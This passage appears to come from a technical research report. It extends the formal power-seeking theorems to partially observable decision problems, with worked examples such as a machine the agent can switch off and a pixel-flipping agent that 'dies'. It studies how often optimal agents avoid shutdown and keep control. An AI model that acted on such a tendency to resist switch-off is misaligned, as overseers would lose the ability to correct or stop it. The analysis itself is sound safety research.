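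Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to some end, so a properly specified problem would reward that end. They partly agree. Diagnosis fits an ordinary POMDP if the agent gets a reward for a correct final guess. But surveillance never ends in a guess, and a designer may want to separate gathering information from using it, especially when nobody yet knows what the search will find. This is a good defence of belief rewards as an engineering tool, but it doesn't establish that goals about beliefs are as common as goals about the world, or that we should include every conceivable belief reward when we count goals.

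The belief rewards that people actually use have a recognisable purpose. A common one is negative entropy, shifted so that it is never below zero:

ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s).

This is highest when the agent is certain and lowest when every hidden state is equally probable. For the coin, it is 1 when the agent is certain of either state and 0 when it considers both equally probable. In active localisation, an example in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), the agent tries to work out its own state rather than reach a destination. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) includes a reward that the agent gets whenever the probability it assigns to a visitor's most likely location exceeds a threshold.

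Molloy mentions covert and privacy-preserving control, where the aim is instead to increase uncertainty, and gives the example of a reward that rises as the belief approaches the uniform distribution. The argument that free information cannot hurt fails for such goals, because it relied on the agent being free to ignore the information. An agent rewarded for being unsure about the coin loses that reward if it glimpses the coin, and it can't get the reward back by acting as though it had seen nothing. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function is still convex if the belief reward is convex, but many rewards for uncertainty are not convex.

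In a ρPOMDP, an agent still needs only its belief to choose actions. If it can reach only finitely many beliefs, those beliefs are the states of a finite, fully observed MDP, and the 2021 theorems apply to that MDP without modification. Orbits would be infinite if the agent could reach infinitely many beliefs.

In the machine example, the agent can end up with one of four beliefs: certain that the machine is off, certain of heads, certain of tails, or evenly divided between heads and tails. If all four have different rewards, switching off is best in one quarter of the ways to assign those rewards to the beliefs. Leaving the machine on is therefore best three times as often as switching off, compared with twice as often when rewards are assigned to hidden states. The ratio is higher because some assignments give the highest reward to not knowing how the coin landed.

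### Most permuted belief rewards are about beliefs

If we treat a reward on hidden states as a reward on beliefs and apply the theorems to its permutations, most of those permutations are no longer rewards on hidden states. For example, with the machine left on, a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails gives the three beliefs about the coin rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, which can be arranged in six ways. The fourth column of the table gives the average of the first two numbers in each arrangement, which any reward on hidden states would have to assign to the third belief.

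| Surely heads | Surely tails | Half and half | Value a hidden-state reward needs for half and half | Best belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | surely heads |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | surely tails |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | surely heads |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | surely tails |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | half and half |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | half and half |

Only the first two rows come from rewards on hidden states. Swapping the first and third numbers of the first row gives the fifth row, 0.5, 0 and 1. No values for heads and tails could produce the fifth row, because the half-and-half belief would have to be worth the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, instead of 1.

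This violates condition 2 of Turner and Tadepalli's definition 3.5, which requires the permuted parameters to be among those under consideration. Let Θ be the set of belief rewards that come from rewards on hidden states. Let A be the option of turning the coin heads up and B the option of tossing it, and suppose that the agent always picks the best of the three levers. The first row favours A. Condition 1 requires a permutation that makes the agent pick B instead, which happens only in the last two rows. Neither row is in Θ, so every permutation that satisfies condition 1 violates condition 2.

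The theorem's conclusion, that B is best at least as often as A, also fails when goals are restricted to Θ. Across all six arrangements, A is best in two and B is best in two, which agrees with the theorem applied to arbitrary belief rewards. Turner and Tadepalli allow for a restricted set of goals by counting only the part of the orbit inside Θ, which here is the first two rows. A is best in one of those rows and B in neither.

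The sets of belief rewards used in practice have the same problem. The last two rows of the table aren't convex, so the set of convex rewards used by Araya-López and colleagues isn't closed under permutation. Permuting a reward for knowing the answer can produce one that isn't for knowing anything. For example, negative entropy gives the three beliefs rewards of 1, 1 and 0, but one of the two other members of its orbit, 0, 1 and 1, rewards the agent for anything except being sure of heads.

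### When the set of goals is closed

The problem with the coin in a box can also arise in other POMDPs. The following result, derived here, covers any POMDP with a finite number of reachable beliefs, as long as there are at least two. Permuting a reward on hidden states across the reachable beliefs always gives another reward on hidden states if and only if those beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no belief, written as a list of probabilities, is a weighted sum of the others, where the weights may be negative.

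If the beliefs are independent, we can assign them any numbers and find hidden-state values that produce those numbers. Permuting the numbers therefore always gives another assignment that some hidden-state values produce.

If they are not independent, there are weights cᵢ, not all zero, that make the sum of cᵢbᵢ zero in every entry. Every reward on hidden states then satisfies

Σᵢ cᵢ ρ(bᵢ) = 0.

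The probabilities in each belief sum to one, so the weights must sum to zero, and at least two of them must differ. Call these two c₁ and c₂. If swapping the rewards of b₁ and b₂ always gave another reward on hidden states, the same equation would hold after the swap. Subtracting one version from the other gives

(c₁ − c₂)(ρ(b₁) − ρ(b₂)) = 0.

Every reward on hidden states would therefore have to give b₁ and b₂ the same expected reward. But two different beliefs assign different probabilities to some hidden state, so a reward for that state alone has a different expected value under each. This swap must therefore take some reward outside the set.

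With N hidden states, at most N beliefs can be linearly independent. Closure under all permutations therefore fails whenever the agent can reach more than N beliefs, as in the coin example, which has three beliefs and two states.

Removing the lever that turns the coin tails up leaves two linearly independent beliefs, a 100% chance of heads and a 50% chance of heads. If heads has value 1 and tails has value 0, the rewards for these beliefs are 1 and 0.5. Swapping the rewards requires values of 0.5 for heads and 1.5 for tails. This is still a goal about the coin, though it isn't a rearrangement of the original values. If goals also had to keep the values of heads and tails between 0 and 1, this goal would be excluded and closure under swaps would fail again.

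Some permutations of beliefs may be harmless even when closure fails in general. Swapping certainty of heads with certainty of tails keeps every reward on hidden states linear, because it only relabels the sides of the coin. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, including certainty about each hidden state, relabellings of the states are the only permutations that keep every such reward linear. Such a permutation must preserve averages, so a belief halfway between two others must still be halfway between them afterwards. It therefore sends corners of the belief simplex, where the agent is certain of the state, to corners.

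### Utilities over observation histories

In 2021, Turner proposed an approach that uses neither hidden states nor beliefs. The agent has finitely many actions and observations and stops after T steps. A utility function u assigns a number to each sequence of T observations, called an observation history. A policy gives each history a probability, and its expected utility is the dot product of these probabilities with the utilities, much like value in an MDP. The swap argument requires only finite sets of these probability vectors, so it makes no assumption about the hidden states, which could even be infinite in number.

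The drawback is that the agent can no longer replace its history with a belief. In the tiger problem, hearing left and then right leads to the same belief as hearing right and then left. A utility function over histories can assign more utility to one order than the other, and an agent with such a utility function has to remember which order it heard. Turner's approach therefore handles partial observability without using the belief MDP.

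His example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image of n by n pixels through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies", and none of its later choices affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel first, it keeps full control. With n = 100 there are 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, and each sequence of choices produces a different observation history:

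(100 × 100)⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶.

Dying leaves only one history. We can swap it with any of the 10¹⁹⁶ others, so for every utility function, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as flipping the first under at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permuted versions.

The comparison also works for a partial loss of control. If one first action leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels from then on, it can still produce 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) histories. The histories available to an unrestricted agent contain about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set, so the tendency to keep control is correspondingly strong.

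The tendency disappears if utilities also depend on the actions. An action-observation history records what the agent did and saw at each step. A dead agent can still choose pixels, and each sequence of choices gives a different history even though the choices have no effect. Both first moves therefore lead to the same number of histories, so we can pair each history that follows one move with a history that follows the other. If one move is better under some utility function, swapping the paired histories gives a utility function under which the other move is better. Each move is therefore optimal equally often in every orbit. Turner says the resulting optimal behaviour looks like random twitching.

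Rewards on states give an intermediate result. Turner illustrates this with a two-by-two image, which he turns into an MDP by including the time and whether the agent is alive in the state. The agent cares about its long-run average reward, so only the final image counts. Dying leads to one final state, and Turner says surviving gives access to all 16 images of four pixels, which would make survival at least as good in 16 of 17 permutations. That figure is slightly too high because every step flips exactly one pixel, so after 50 flips the number of black pixels has the same parity as at the start. The agent can therefore reach only 8 of the 16 images, and the correct fraction is 8 of 9. The table combines Turner's verdicts with the counts for this small image.

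| Values attach to | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Turner's verdict on the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | none |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | strong |
| States | 1 | 8 (16 in Turner's count) | moderate |

The difference between the first two rows depends on whether each observation includes a record of the agent's previous action, which can look like a trivial modelling choice. If it does, as it might for a robot that senses its own motors, then observation histories distinguish everything that action-observation histories do. For a two-by-two image, the ratio falls from about 3 × 10²⁹:1 to 1:1, even though the physical situation is the same and the agent still dies if it flips the first pixel. The same happens in an MDP whose states contain a log of past actions.

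### Random observations

The guarantee that more histories means a stronger tendency holds only when the agent's actions determine its observations. Each fixed plan then leads to one history with certainty. Any of these histories can be swapped with any other, so only their number matters. If observations are random, each plan leads to a probability distribution over histories, and swapping histories can't change the probabilities in it.

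Suppose one action turns on an orange or a purple light with equal probability, while another turns on a red, green or blue light with equal probability. No relabelling turns a lottery with two equal chances into one with three. Neither action does better for most utility functions either, as a short calculation done here shows. If one colour has a utility of 1 and the other four have 0, the three-colour action does better when the valuable colour is one of its own, which happens in three of the five arrangements. If one colour has a utility of 0 and the other four have 1, the three-colour action does worse when the bad colour is one of its own, again in three of the five arrangements. The action that does better in most arrangements therefore differs between the two orbits.

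This is a serious limitation for partially observable problems. If the agent's actions determine its observations, it can predict each observation before it arrives, so no observation ever changes its belief about the hidden state. The pixel-flipping guarantee therefore covers only problems in which the agent learns nothing from its observations. In the tiger problem, listening is useful because the agent doesn't know what it will hear. The swap argument can still apply to such problems, but only if the probabilities in the two sets of lotteries match exactly, as the theorems also require for a random MDP.

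### What "most" counts

The machine with the closed box shows how much the readings can differ. Its lamp depends only on the agent's first action, so its observations are not random. The last column of the table below assumes that no two values in the goal are equal. For the two kinds of history, the agent stops after pulling a lever.

| Values attach to | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Goals for leaving it on, per goal for switching it off |
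|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Beliefs | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action-observation histories | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An agent with utilities over observation histories is indifferent between the levers, because the lamp looks the same whichever one it pulls. An agent with rewards on hidden states may care a great deal about the coin, even though it will never see the result. Many ordinary goals are of this kind. Someone who makes a will cares how the money is spent after their death, but the will would be worthless under a theory that counted only their future observations. Conversely, tampering with the webcam gives an agent more possible observation histories without changing anything else in the world, and this counts as a gain in options if options are measured by observation histories.

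Counting over beliefs has a different oddity. Suppose we add eight levers that leave the coin heads up with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, except 0.5, which the tossing lever already provides. The agent can now end up in eleven beliefs about the coin, so leaving the machine on is optimal eleven times as often as switching it off. For rewards on hidden states, the ratio is still two to one, because the new levers only mix heads and tails in other proportions and so are never the only best choice.

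With three levers again but a glass lid on the box, the agent sees how the coin lands. It can end up certain of heads or certain of tails, but no longer evenly divided between them. The observation histories now also distinguish heads from tails. Tossing the coin is a lottery between these two outcomes and is never the only best option. Rewards on hidden states, rewards on beliefs and utilities over observation histories therefore all give a ratio of two to one.

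## When the symmetry argument carries over to belief states

If goals are rewards on hidden states, every orbit is finite, so the "most" relation still makes sense in a POMDP. The agent's options are harder to handle. Turner and colleagues use a finite list of visit distributions, one for each rule from states to actions, but an agent that can't see the state follows rules from histories to actions, and there are infinitely many of those over an unlimited future. The swap argument still works as long as it compares only two actions. The proofs and counts below are new except where the text names a source.

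### Time spent in hidden states

Fix a starting belief b₀, and let π be any plan that chooses each action from the actions and observations so far, perhaps with the help of random draws. The hidden state still changes while the agent follows π, so we can add up the discounted time spent in each one:

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

The agent may never know which state it is in, but T, O, b₀ and π determine this vector completely. It has N entries, one for each hidden state, and they sum to 1/(1 − γ), as in an MDP.

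Beliefs enter through the law of total probability. Averaging the belief bₜ at step t over all the histories that might have occurred gives back the plain probability of each state, so E[bₜ(s)] = Pr(sₜ = s) and

f = Σₜ γᵗ E[bₜ].

In the tiger problem, for example, one sound moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15, with equal probability. The average belief is still 0.5, because listening doesn't move the tiger. Observations affect f only through the actions the agent takes in response to them.

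If r is a reward vector on the hidden states, the expected reward at step t is E[bₜ] · r, and the value of the plan is f · r. This is the same dot product as in a fully observed problem. The belief MDP may have infinitely many states, and a record of the time spent at each belief would then be infinitely long. For rewards on hidden states we don't need that record, because the N totals in f determine the value.

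The option set at a belief is the set of all such vectors the agent can bring about from that belief. Since plans may be randomized, every mixture of two options is also an option. Mixtures never raise the best achievable value, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of the options in it.

### Why hidden information can only remove options

Suppose a second agent faces the same dynamics and the same b₀ but sees the state. Each fixed rule from states to actions has a visit distribution from each possible starting state, and averaging these with the weights in b₀ gives one distribution per rule. These averages form a finite set F. Every option of the agent that can't see the state lies in the convex hull of F, which is the set of all weighted averages of F's members.

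To prove this, suppose some option f lay outside the convex hull of F. Because F is finite, its hull is closed, so a plane would separate f from it, giving a reward vector r with f · r > x · r for every x in F. But the agent that sees the state can imitate the one that doesn't by ignoring the state, generating an artificial observation at each step with the probabilities in O, and following the same plan π. Its optimal value under r is therefore at least f · r. In a finite MDP, a single fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting state, so F has a member x with x · r ≥ f · r, which is a contradiction.

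An agent can lose many of its options when it can't observe the full state, as a small example shows. A room has two exits, x and y, and both are terminal states. A switch is in position 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent presses button 1 or button 2 once. If the button matches the switch, the agent leaves through x, and otherwise it leaves through y. An agent that sees the switch can reach x for certain, y for certain, or any mixture of the two, so its long-run options fill a line segment. An agent that doesn't see the switch leaves through each exit with probability ½ whichever button it presses, so its only option is the midpoint of that segment.

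The loss can shrink one branch of a problem more than another, in which case a copy that exists under full observation can disappear.

### The swap argument without a finite list

At belief b, let A be the set of options after action a′ and B the set of options after action a. The agent commits only to the first action, so it can choose differently if it later returns to the same belief.

Every option in A and B includes the current step, which contributes the vector b. Since b · r adds the same amount to every option, we can remove b from all of them without changing whether A or B has the higher value. The relabelling can then move the states the agent might be in now, which matters when b puts weight on several states.

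An infinite set may have no best member, so define m(X, r) as the supremum of x · r over X, which is the smallest number that no option in X exceeds. It is finite because no entry of any option exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Suppose φ swaps state labels in pairs and φA lies inside B. Suppose also that r favours A, so that m(A, r) > m(B, r). Then

m(B, φr) ≥ m(φA, φr) = m(A, r) > m(B, r) ≥ m(φA, r) = m(A, φr).

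This is the original swap argument with suprema in place of maxima. The inequalities at the two ends still hold, because the supremum over a set is at least as large as the supremum over any subset, and the equalities hold as before. No step depends on how many options there are or on what the agent observes.

So φr favours B. The same pairing as before shows that, for every reward function on the hidden states, the best plan starting with action a is better than the best plan starting with action a′ under at least as many of the function's permutations as it is worse. The only assumption about the POMDP is that B contains a copy of A.

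We can weaken that assumption to require only that every member of φA be a weighted average of members of B, or a limit of such averages. Adding these to B doesn't change m(B, r), because averages and limits can't exceed the supremum.

### Finding a copy

Nobody can check an infinite option set member by member, so we need a test that uses the model itself. Let β′ and β be the agent's probabilities for the hidden state just after a′ and a, before the next observation arrives. B contains a copy of A, at least in the weaker sense, if some pairwise relabelling φ satisfies three conditions:

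- Relabelling turns β′ into β.
- Each action c that the agent can take after a′ has a partner d that it can take after a, with T(φs, d, φs′) = T(s, c, s′) for every state s it might have reached and every s′.
- The sensors after a are at least as informative about the relabelled states as the sensors after a′ are about the original ones.

The partner d may depend on c but not on s. In a fully observed problem, the agent could use a different partner in each state, but an agent that can't tell the states apart cannot follow such a matching.

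If the states reachable after a′ and those after a don't overlap, requiring φ to swap labels in pairs doesn't rule out any matching. Any one-to-one matching from the states after a′ to states after a becomes a pairwise swap if we also map each matched state back to its partner and leave the other states fixed. Extra states or actions in the branch after a don't break the argument, because the agent can ignore them.

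The informativeness condition uses a comparison introduced by the statistician David Blackwell. One sensor is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its readings can reproduce the readings of the other. Here this means that there is a table of probabilities G(o′ | o), the same for all hidden states, such that

O(s′, c, o′) = Σₒ G(o′ | o) O(φs′, d, o)

for every state s′ that the agent might reach by taking c. The same must hold for the first observation, with a′ and a in place of c and d.

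For example, suppose one branch gives the tiger agent hearing that is 85% accurate and the other gives it hearing that is 65% accurate. In the better branch, the agent can imitate the worse hearing by reversing each report with probability 2/7, since

0.85 × 5/7 + 0.15 × 2/7 = 0.65.

No amount of added noise will turn 65% accuracy into 85%.

These conditions are sufficient because, in the branch after a, the agent can use the noise to imitate any plan π for the branch after a′. It does this by keeping a pretend history. Each time the agent observes o, it draws an artificial observation o′ from G and adds it to the pretend history. It looks up the action c that π would choose there, records c, and takes the partner d instead. The hidden state starts with the right probabilities, up to relabelling, because φβ′ = β. At each later step, the matching transitions give the right probabilities for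 the next state, and the noise gives the right probabilities for the artificial observation in every state. By induction, the hidden states and the pretend history have the same joint distribution as the hidden states and real history would have under π, with the state labels swapped. So if π produces the option f, the imitation produces φf.

The imitation only shows that the best plan in the better-informed branch is at least as good as any plan the agent could copy. An optimal agent would not spoil its own observations.

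We can apply this to two rooms of the kind described above, one lit and one dark. The agent sees the switch only in the lit room, and each room has its own pair of exits. The rooms are otherwise identical, so the lit room's options contain a copy of the dark room's, and most goals favour the lit room in the technical sense of "most". If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the lit room is worth the higher of its two exit rewards and the dark room is worth the average of its two. With exit rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the lit room is better in 16 of the 24 arrangements, the dark room is better in 4, and they tie in 4. With a reward of 1 at one exit and 0 at the others, each room is better in two of the four arrangements. The guarantee for these rooms is therefore only one to one, even though the ratio is much higher in some orbits.

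Some pairs of sensors also cannot be ranked. Suppose there are three hidden states, and one sensor reports only whether the state is 1 while another reports only whether it is 3. Adding noise to either sensor's reports cannot reproduce the other's. A relabelling that matches each state with the state of the same number therefore fails the test in both directions. If the dynamics treat states 1 and 3 alike, a relabelling that swaps them will match the sensors exactly.

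### Published definitions of POMDP symmetry

Other researchers have defined symmetries of POMDPs to solve them faster. In *The Permutable POMDP*, Doshi and Roy (2008) consider systems that must find out what a user wants, such as a media player that must choose between the television and a CD. Their theorem covers problems in which every permutation of the states has a matching change of actions and observations that leaves the rewards, transition probabilities and observation probabilities the same. It then matters only how uncertain the agent is, not which states it is uncertain about. A solver can therefore sort the probabilities in each belief from highest to lowest and store only the sorted version, which lets it work with exponentially fewer beliefs.

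For example, the question "How can I help you?" satisfies Doshi and Roy's conditions if the system recognises every request equally well and, when it errs, is equally likely to choose any of the other requests. Doshi and Roy acknowledge that some real requests are easier to confuse than others, and they offer the symmetric model as an approximation. The tiger problem satisfies the conditions exactly, because swapping left and right for the tiger, the doors and the sounds leaves the problem unchanged. This is why the one-step value V₁(p) found earlier equals V₁(1 − p).

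Researchers more often look for particular relabellings than require every permutation to work. Kim (2008), in *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms*, looks for symmetries that relabel states, actions and observations together. Kang and Kim (2012), in *Exploiting symmetries for single- and multi-agent partially observable stochastic domains*, also treat problems with several agents. For teams with a shared reward, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a definition equivalent to Kang and Kim's.

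Similar definitions appear in robotics. In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024), a robot has to open a drawer but can't see whether it is locked, and rotating the whole scene rotates the optimal solution with it. *MIRROR* (2026) states the conditions for general measurable spaces, which may be infinite. The transition probabilities, observation probabilities and reward must all stay the same when the relabelling acts on everything at once.

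A copy differs from these symmetries in several ways.

| | Symmetry in Kang and Kim's sense | Copy of one branch in another |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | stay the same | vary, and move with the state labels |
| Dynamics | match across the whole model | the larger branch reproduces the smaller one |
| Observations | match one to one | may be more informative in the larger branch |
| Relabelling of states | any permutation | swaps in pairs |

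The relabelling must be allowed to change the reward, because the power-seeking theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. If a relabelling left the reward unchanged and swapped a with a′ at the agent's current belief, both actions would have the same value under that reward.

The one-way fit also matters. Suppose a pairwise relabelling preserves the dynamics and sensors of the whole model, leaves the current belief unchanged and exchanges a with a′. Then each option set contains a copy of the other, and in every orbit as many reward functions favour a as favour a′, so there is no tendency either way. A tendency can appear only if one branch offers something that the other lacks.

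For goals defined on hidden states, the relabelling has to match the hidden dynamics as well as the observations. Suppose two branches each contain a coin in a closed box, but the agent can turn the coin over in only one of them. The agent might still see the same things in both, so matching observations alone would not show that it has the same choices in each. *MIRROR* separately defines observable symmetry, which concerns recorded observations, actions and rewards.

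The component-by-component test above is stricter than necessary, though. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a related result for finite-horizon games with several agents. If a relabelling preserves the transition, observation and reward functions separately, then relabelling any policy relabels its values in the same way. The converse is false, and they construct a two-stage game in which a relabelling preserves all the values but not every component. Their definition compares values at every combination of state and history, so it doesn't depend on where the game starts. To compare expected returns from the start, they also require the relabelling to preserve the initial distribution, a condition much like the one on β′ and β here.

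Copies also need not match in every detail. If only the final state matters, for example, two branches can follow completely different routes and still lead to matching option sets.

Checking a proposed relabelling is fairly easy. The first two conditions are lists of equations, and finding the noise table G means solving linear equations with non-negative unknowns. Finding a relabelling to check may be much harder. According to *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), earlier work had shown that automatically discovering the symmetries of a discrete MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. An MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so allowing partial observability can't make the general problem easier. Kim also treats the search as a graph problem, and reports that the graphs in experiments were sparse enough for their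 symmetries to be found quickly.

### A nine-state problem with no observations

An unfinished public note applies Turner's results to a POMDP in which the agent always receives the same observation and so learns nothing. The POMDP has a starting state, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, and six terminal states: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ and y₃. The probabilities below are simple ones chosen for this report. From the start, one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂. At s₁, the agent chooses between an even chance of x₁ or y₁ and an even chance of x₂ or y₂. At s₂, both actions give an even chance of x₃ or y₃.

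Since no observation distinguishes the outcomes, the belief MDP is deterministic. The agent finishes with one of three beliefs, M₁, M₂ or M₃, each split evenly between the two terminal states in the pair with the same number. Going to s₁ keeps M₁ and M₂ available, and going to s₂ leaves only M₃.

The note relies on theorem A.13 of an unpublished draft by Turner. In the published appendix by Turner and Tadepalli, theorem A.13 is the n-to-one bound described earlier for procedures that depend only on expected utilities. Maximising expected reward over hidden states is such a procedure, since the expected reward of M₁ is the average of the rewards at x₁ and y₁.

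To apply the theorem, let A contain M₃, let B contain M₁ and M₂, and let C contain all three. Two relabellings do the work:

- φ₁ swaps x₃ with x₁ and y₃ with y₁. It exchanges M₃ with M₁ and leaves M₂ alone.
- φ₂ swaps x₃ with x₂ and y₃ with y₂. It exchanges M₃ with M₂ and leaves M₁ alone.

Each relabelling maps A onto its own part of B, leaves the other part unchanged and maps C onto itself. B therefore contains two copies of A, and the theorem guarantees that at least twice as many permutations favour s₁ as favour s₂.

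Counting the arrangements confirms this. If the six terminal states have rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the pair that includes the 32 is always best, so s₁ is better in 480 of the 720 arrangements and s₂ in the other 240. If two terminal states have a reward of 1 and the other four have 0, s₁ is better in six of the fifteen arrangements, s₂ is better in one, and they tie in eight.

The chances need not be even. If each pair had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, we could still match the likelier state in one pair with the likelier state in another. But the relabellings fail if the probabilities differ from pair to pair, such as 0.9 and 0.1 in one and even chances in another.

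The two-to-one guarantee depends on ignoring the time spent at s₁ and s₂. With discounting, these visits count towards the options, so a relabelling that turns the M₃ option into the M₁ option also has to swap s₂ with s₁. That swap also turns "pass through s₁ and finish in M₂" into "pass through s₂ and finish in M₂", which the agent can't do. The relabelling no longer leaves the rest of B unchanged or maps C onto itself, so theorem A.13 doesn't apply.

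The ratio can fall below two to one. When one of the nine states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, s₁ is better in five of the nine arrangements, s₂ is better in three, and the two tie when the reward is at the start. This holds for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. With rewards of 0 to 8 and a discount rate of 0.1, the intermediate states s₁ and s₂ matter so much that the one with the higher reward is always the better choice, so each is better in exactly half of the arrangements.

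The swap argument still guarantees a ratio of at least one to one for an optimal agent, because it requires only one copy of the M₃ option among the options through s₁. Every plan goes through either s₁ or s₂, so no third option can affect the ratio.

### Third options under uncertainty

Proposition 6.9 also requires any other action to lead to different states than a and a′ do, unless it is equivalent to one of them. Uncertainty makes this condition harder to satisfy, because an action with one outcome in each hidden state can have several outcomes from a belief that covers all those states.

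Suppose action a′ leads to terminal state 1 and action a leads to terminal state 2. A third action, c, leads to state 2 if a switch is up and to state 3 if it is down. An agent that sees the switch meets the condition in both cases. With the switch up, c is equivalent to a, and with the switch down, c leads to a state that neither a nor a′ can reach. In both cases, a and a′ are optimal equally often.

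If the switch is hidden and the agent believes it is up with probability ¾, c leads to state 2 with probability ¾ and to state 3 with probability ¼. This is the same lottery as in the earlier example of a third action, where the randomness came from the environment. Again a′ is optimal more often than a, this time only because the agent can't see the switch, even though each beats the other equally often in a two-way comparison.

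The disjoint-support condition of theorem 6.13 has the same weakness. Return to the nine-state problem and suppose the agent isn't sure how its controls are wired. With probability 0.9 they work as before, and with probability 0.1 the first two actions are reversed. Aiming for s₁ now leads to

0.9M₁ + 0.1M₃ or 0.9M₂ + 0.1M₃,

and aiming for s₂ leads to

0.1M₁ + 0.9M₃ or 0.1M₂ + 0.9M₃.

Every plan gives some probability to x₃ and y₃, so no two sets of options have disjoint support. The copy is also lost, because no relabelling produces it. Swapping the first and third pairs, for example, turns 0.1M₁ + 0.9M₃ into an option on the other side, but it turns 0.1M₂ + 0.9M₃ into 0.1M₂ + 0.9M₁, which the agent can't bring about.

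In this case the two-to-one tendency survives without a copy. Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the expected rewards of M₁, M₂ and M₃. The best plan that aims for s₁ is better than the best plan that aims for s₂ by

0.8 × [max(v₁, v₂) − v₃].

The sign is the same as it would be if the agent knew the wiring. The relabellings φ₁ and φ₂ still reverse every choice of s₂, and they never produce the same reward function, since one makes M₁ the best outcome and the other makes M₂ the best. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem 3.6 therefore applies directly. Finding a copy is one way to prove retargetability. When there is no copy, it may be possible to check retargetability itself in small problems.

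Grouping the options differently can also remove the need for disjoint support. Suppose the agent cares only about which state it is in at a fixed deadline. One action is certain to put it in an "off" state. For each of n other states, the agent also has a plan that begins with a different action and is certain to finish there. We can then compare "off" with all the other actions together instead of with one alternative.

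If "off" is strictly best, its reward is higher than that of each of the n states. Swapping the reward of "off" with that of one of these states, y, means the agent can be certain of getting the old reward for "off" by going to y, so some other action becomes strictly better than switching off. After the swap, y has a higher reward than any of the other n − 1 states, so swaps with different states always produce different reward functions. At least n times as many permutations therefore favour some other action as favour switching off.

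Every option is on one side of the comparison or the other, so it doesn't matter what else the other actions might lead to or how their outcomes overlap. In the example of the coin in the closed box, heads and tails are two such states, which gives the two-to-one ratio found earlier. The agent never sees the coin, but it can be certain of the result because it knows what each lever does. If the levers worked only 95% of the time, the agent could no longer be certain of either state, and no relabelling would turn the certainty of "off" into one of its remaining options.

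## How indistinguishable states break the symmetry

An unreliable sensor can limit an agent in the same way as unreliable actions. If an agent can't tell which of two rooms it is in, it may be unable to guarantee any particular outcome, even though every exit from both rooms works reliably. A single small problem is enough to measure this loss of control. The counts and derivations below are new except where the text names a source.

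### The unreliable-sensor problem

The agent first chooses Stop or Go. Stop leads to a terminal state z. Go puts the agent in room x or room y with equal probability, and each room has a left exit and a right exit. In x, the left exit leads to the terminal state g1 and the right exit to the terminal state g2. In y, these destinations are swapped. Before choosing an exit, the agent gets one sensor report, which identifies the room correctly with probability q ≥ ½. Goals are rewards on hidden states, and only the final state counts, so a goal consists of three numbers, one each for z, g1 and g2.

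The agent always knows its room when q = 1, and the report is useless when q = ½. For any q below 1, the two rooms are aliased, since both can produce the same report.

There are two possible reports and two exits, so the agent has four fixed ways to respond.

| Response to the report | Probability of g1 | Probability of g2 |
|---|---|---|
| always left, or always right | ½ | ½ |
| trust the report and aim for g1 | q | 1 − q |
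| trust the report and aim for g2 | 1 − q | q |

The best response is to trust the report and aim for the better exit. Go is therefore worth

q × (higher of the two exit rewards) + (1 − q) × (lower of the two),

and Stop is worth the reward at z.

With a perfect sensor, the agent can guarantee either g1 or g2. As in the Pac-Man case, Go is the better action in 4 of the 6 permutations whenever the three rewards differ. It doesn't matter that the agent lands in x or y by chance, because it can correct for this.

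When q is below 1, Go's option set contains no copy of Stop's. Stop's only option is z with probability 1. Permuting labels turns it into another certain outcome, but no plan that starts with Go reaches g1 or g2 with probability above q. Averaging such plans or taking their limits can't raise the probability above q either, so Go's option set also lacks the weaker kind of copy, which allows those operations.

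### Orbits that favour Stop

Without a copy, the theorems don't apply, and we have to count permutations directly. The table does this for two orbits at q = 0.8. Each row covers two permutations, because swapping the rewards of g1 and g2 changes nothing.

| Reward at z | Rewards at g1 and g2 | Value of Go | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | Stop |
| 1 | 10 and 0 | 8 | Go |
| 0 | 10 and 1 | 8.2 | Go |
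| 10 | 9 and 0 | 7.2 | Stop |
| 9 | 10 and 0 | 8 | Stop |
| 0 | 10 and 9 | 9.8 | Go |

Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 favour Go by 4 to 2, and rewards of 10, 9 and 0 favour Stop by 4 to 2. The orbits differ only when z has the middle reward. Call the three rewards a > b > c. When z has reward b, Go is better exactly if qa + (1 − q)c > b, which is the same as

(b − c)/(a − c) < q.

The left side, which we can call m, is the position of the middle reward on a scale from the worst reward (0) to the best (1). It is 0.1 in the first orbit and 0.9 in the second. Go wins 4 to 2 in orbits where m is below q, and Stop wins 4 to 2 in orbits where m is above q. When m = q, each choice wins in two permutations and the other two are ties.

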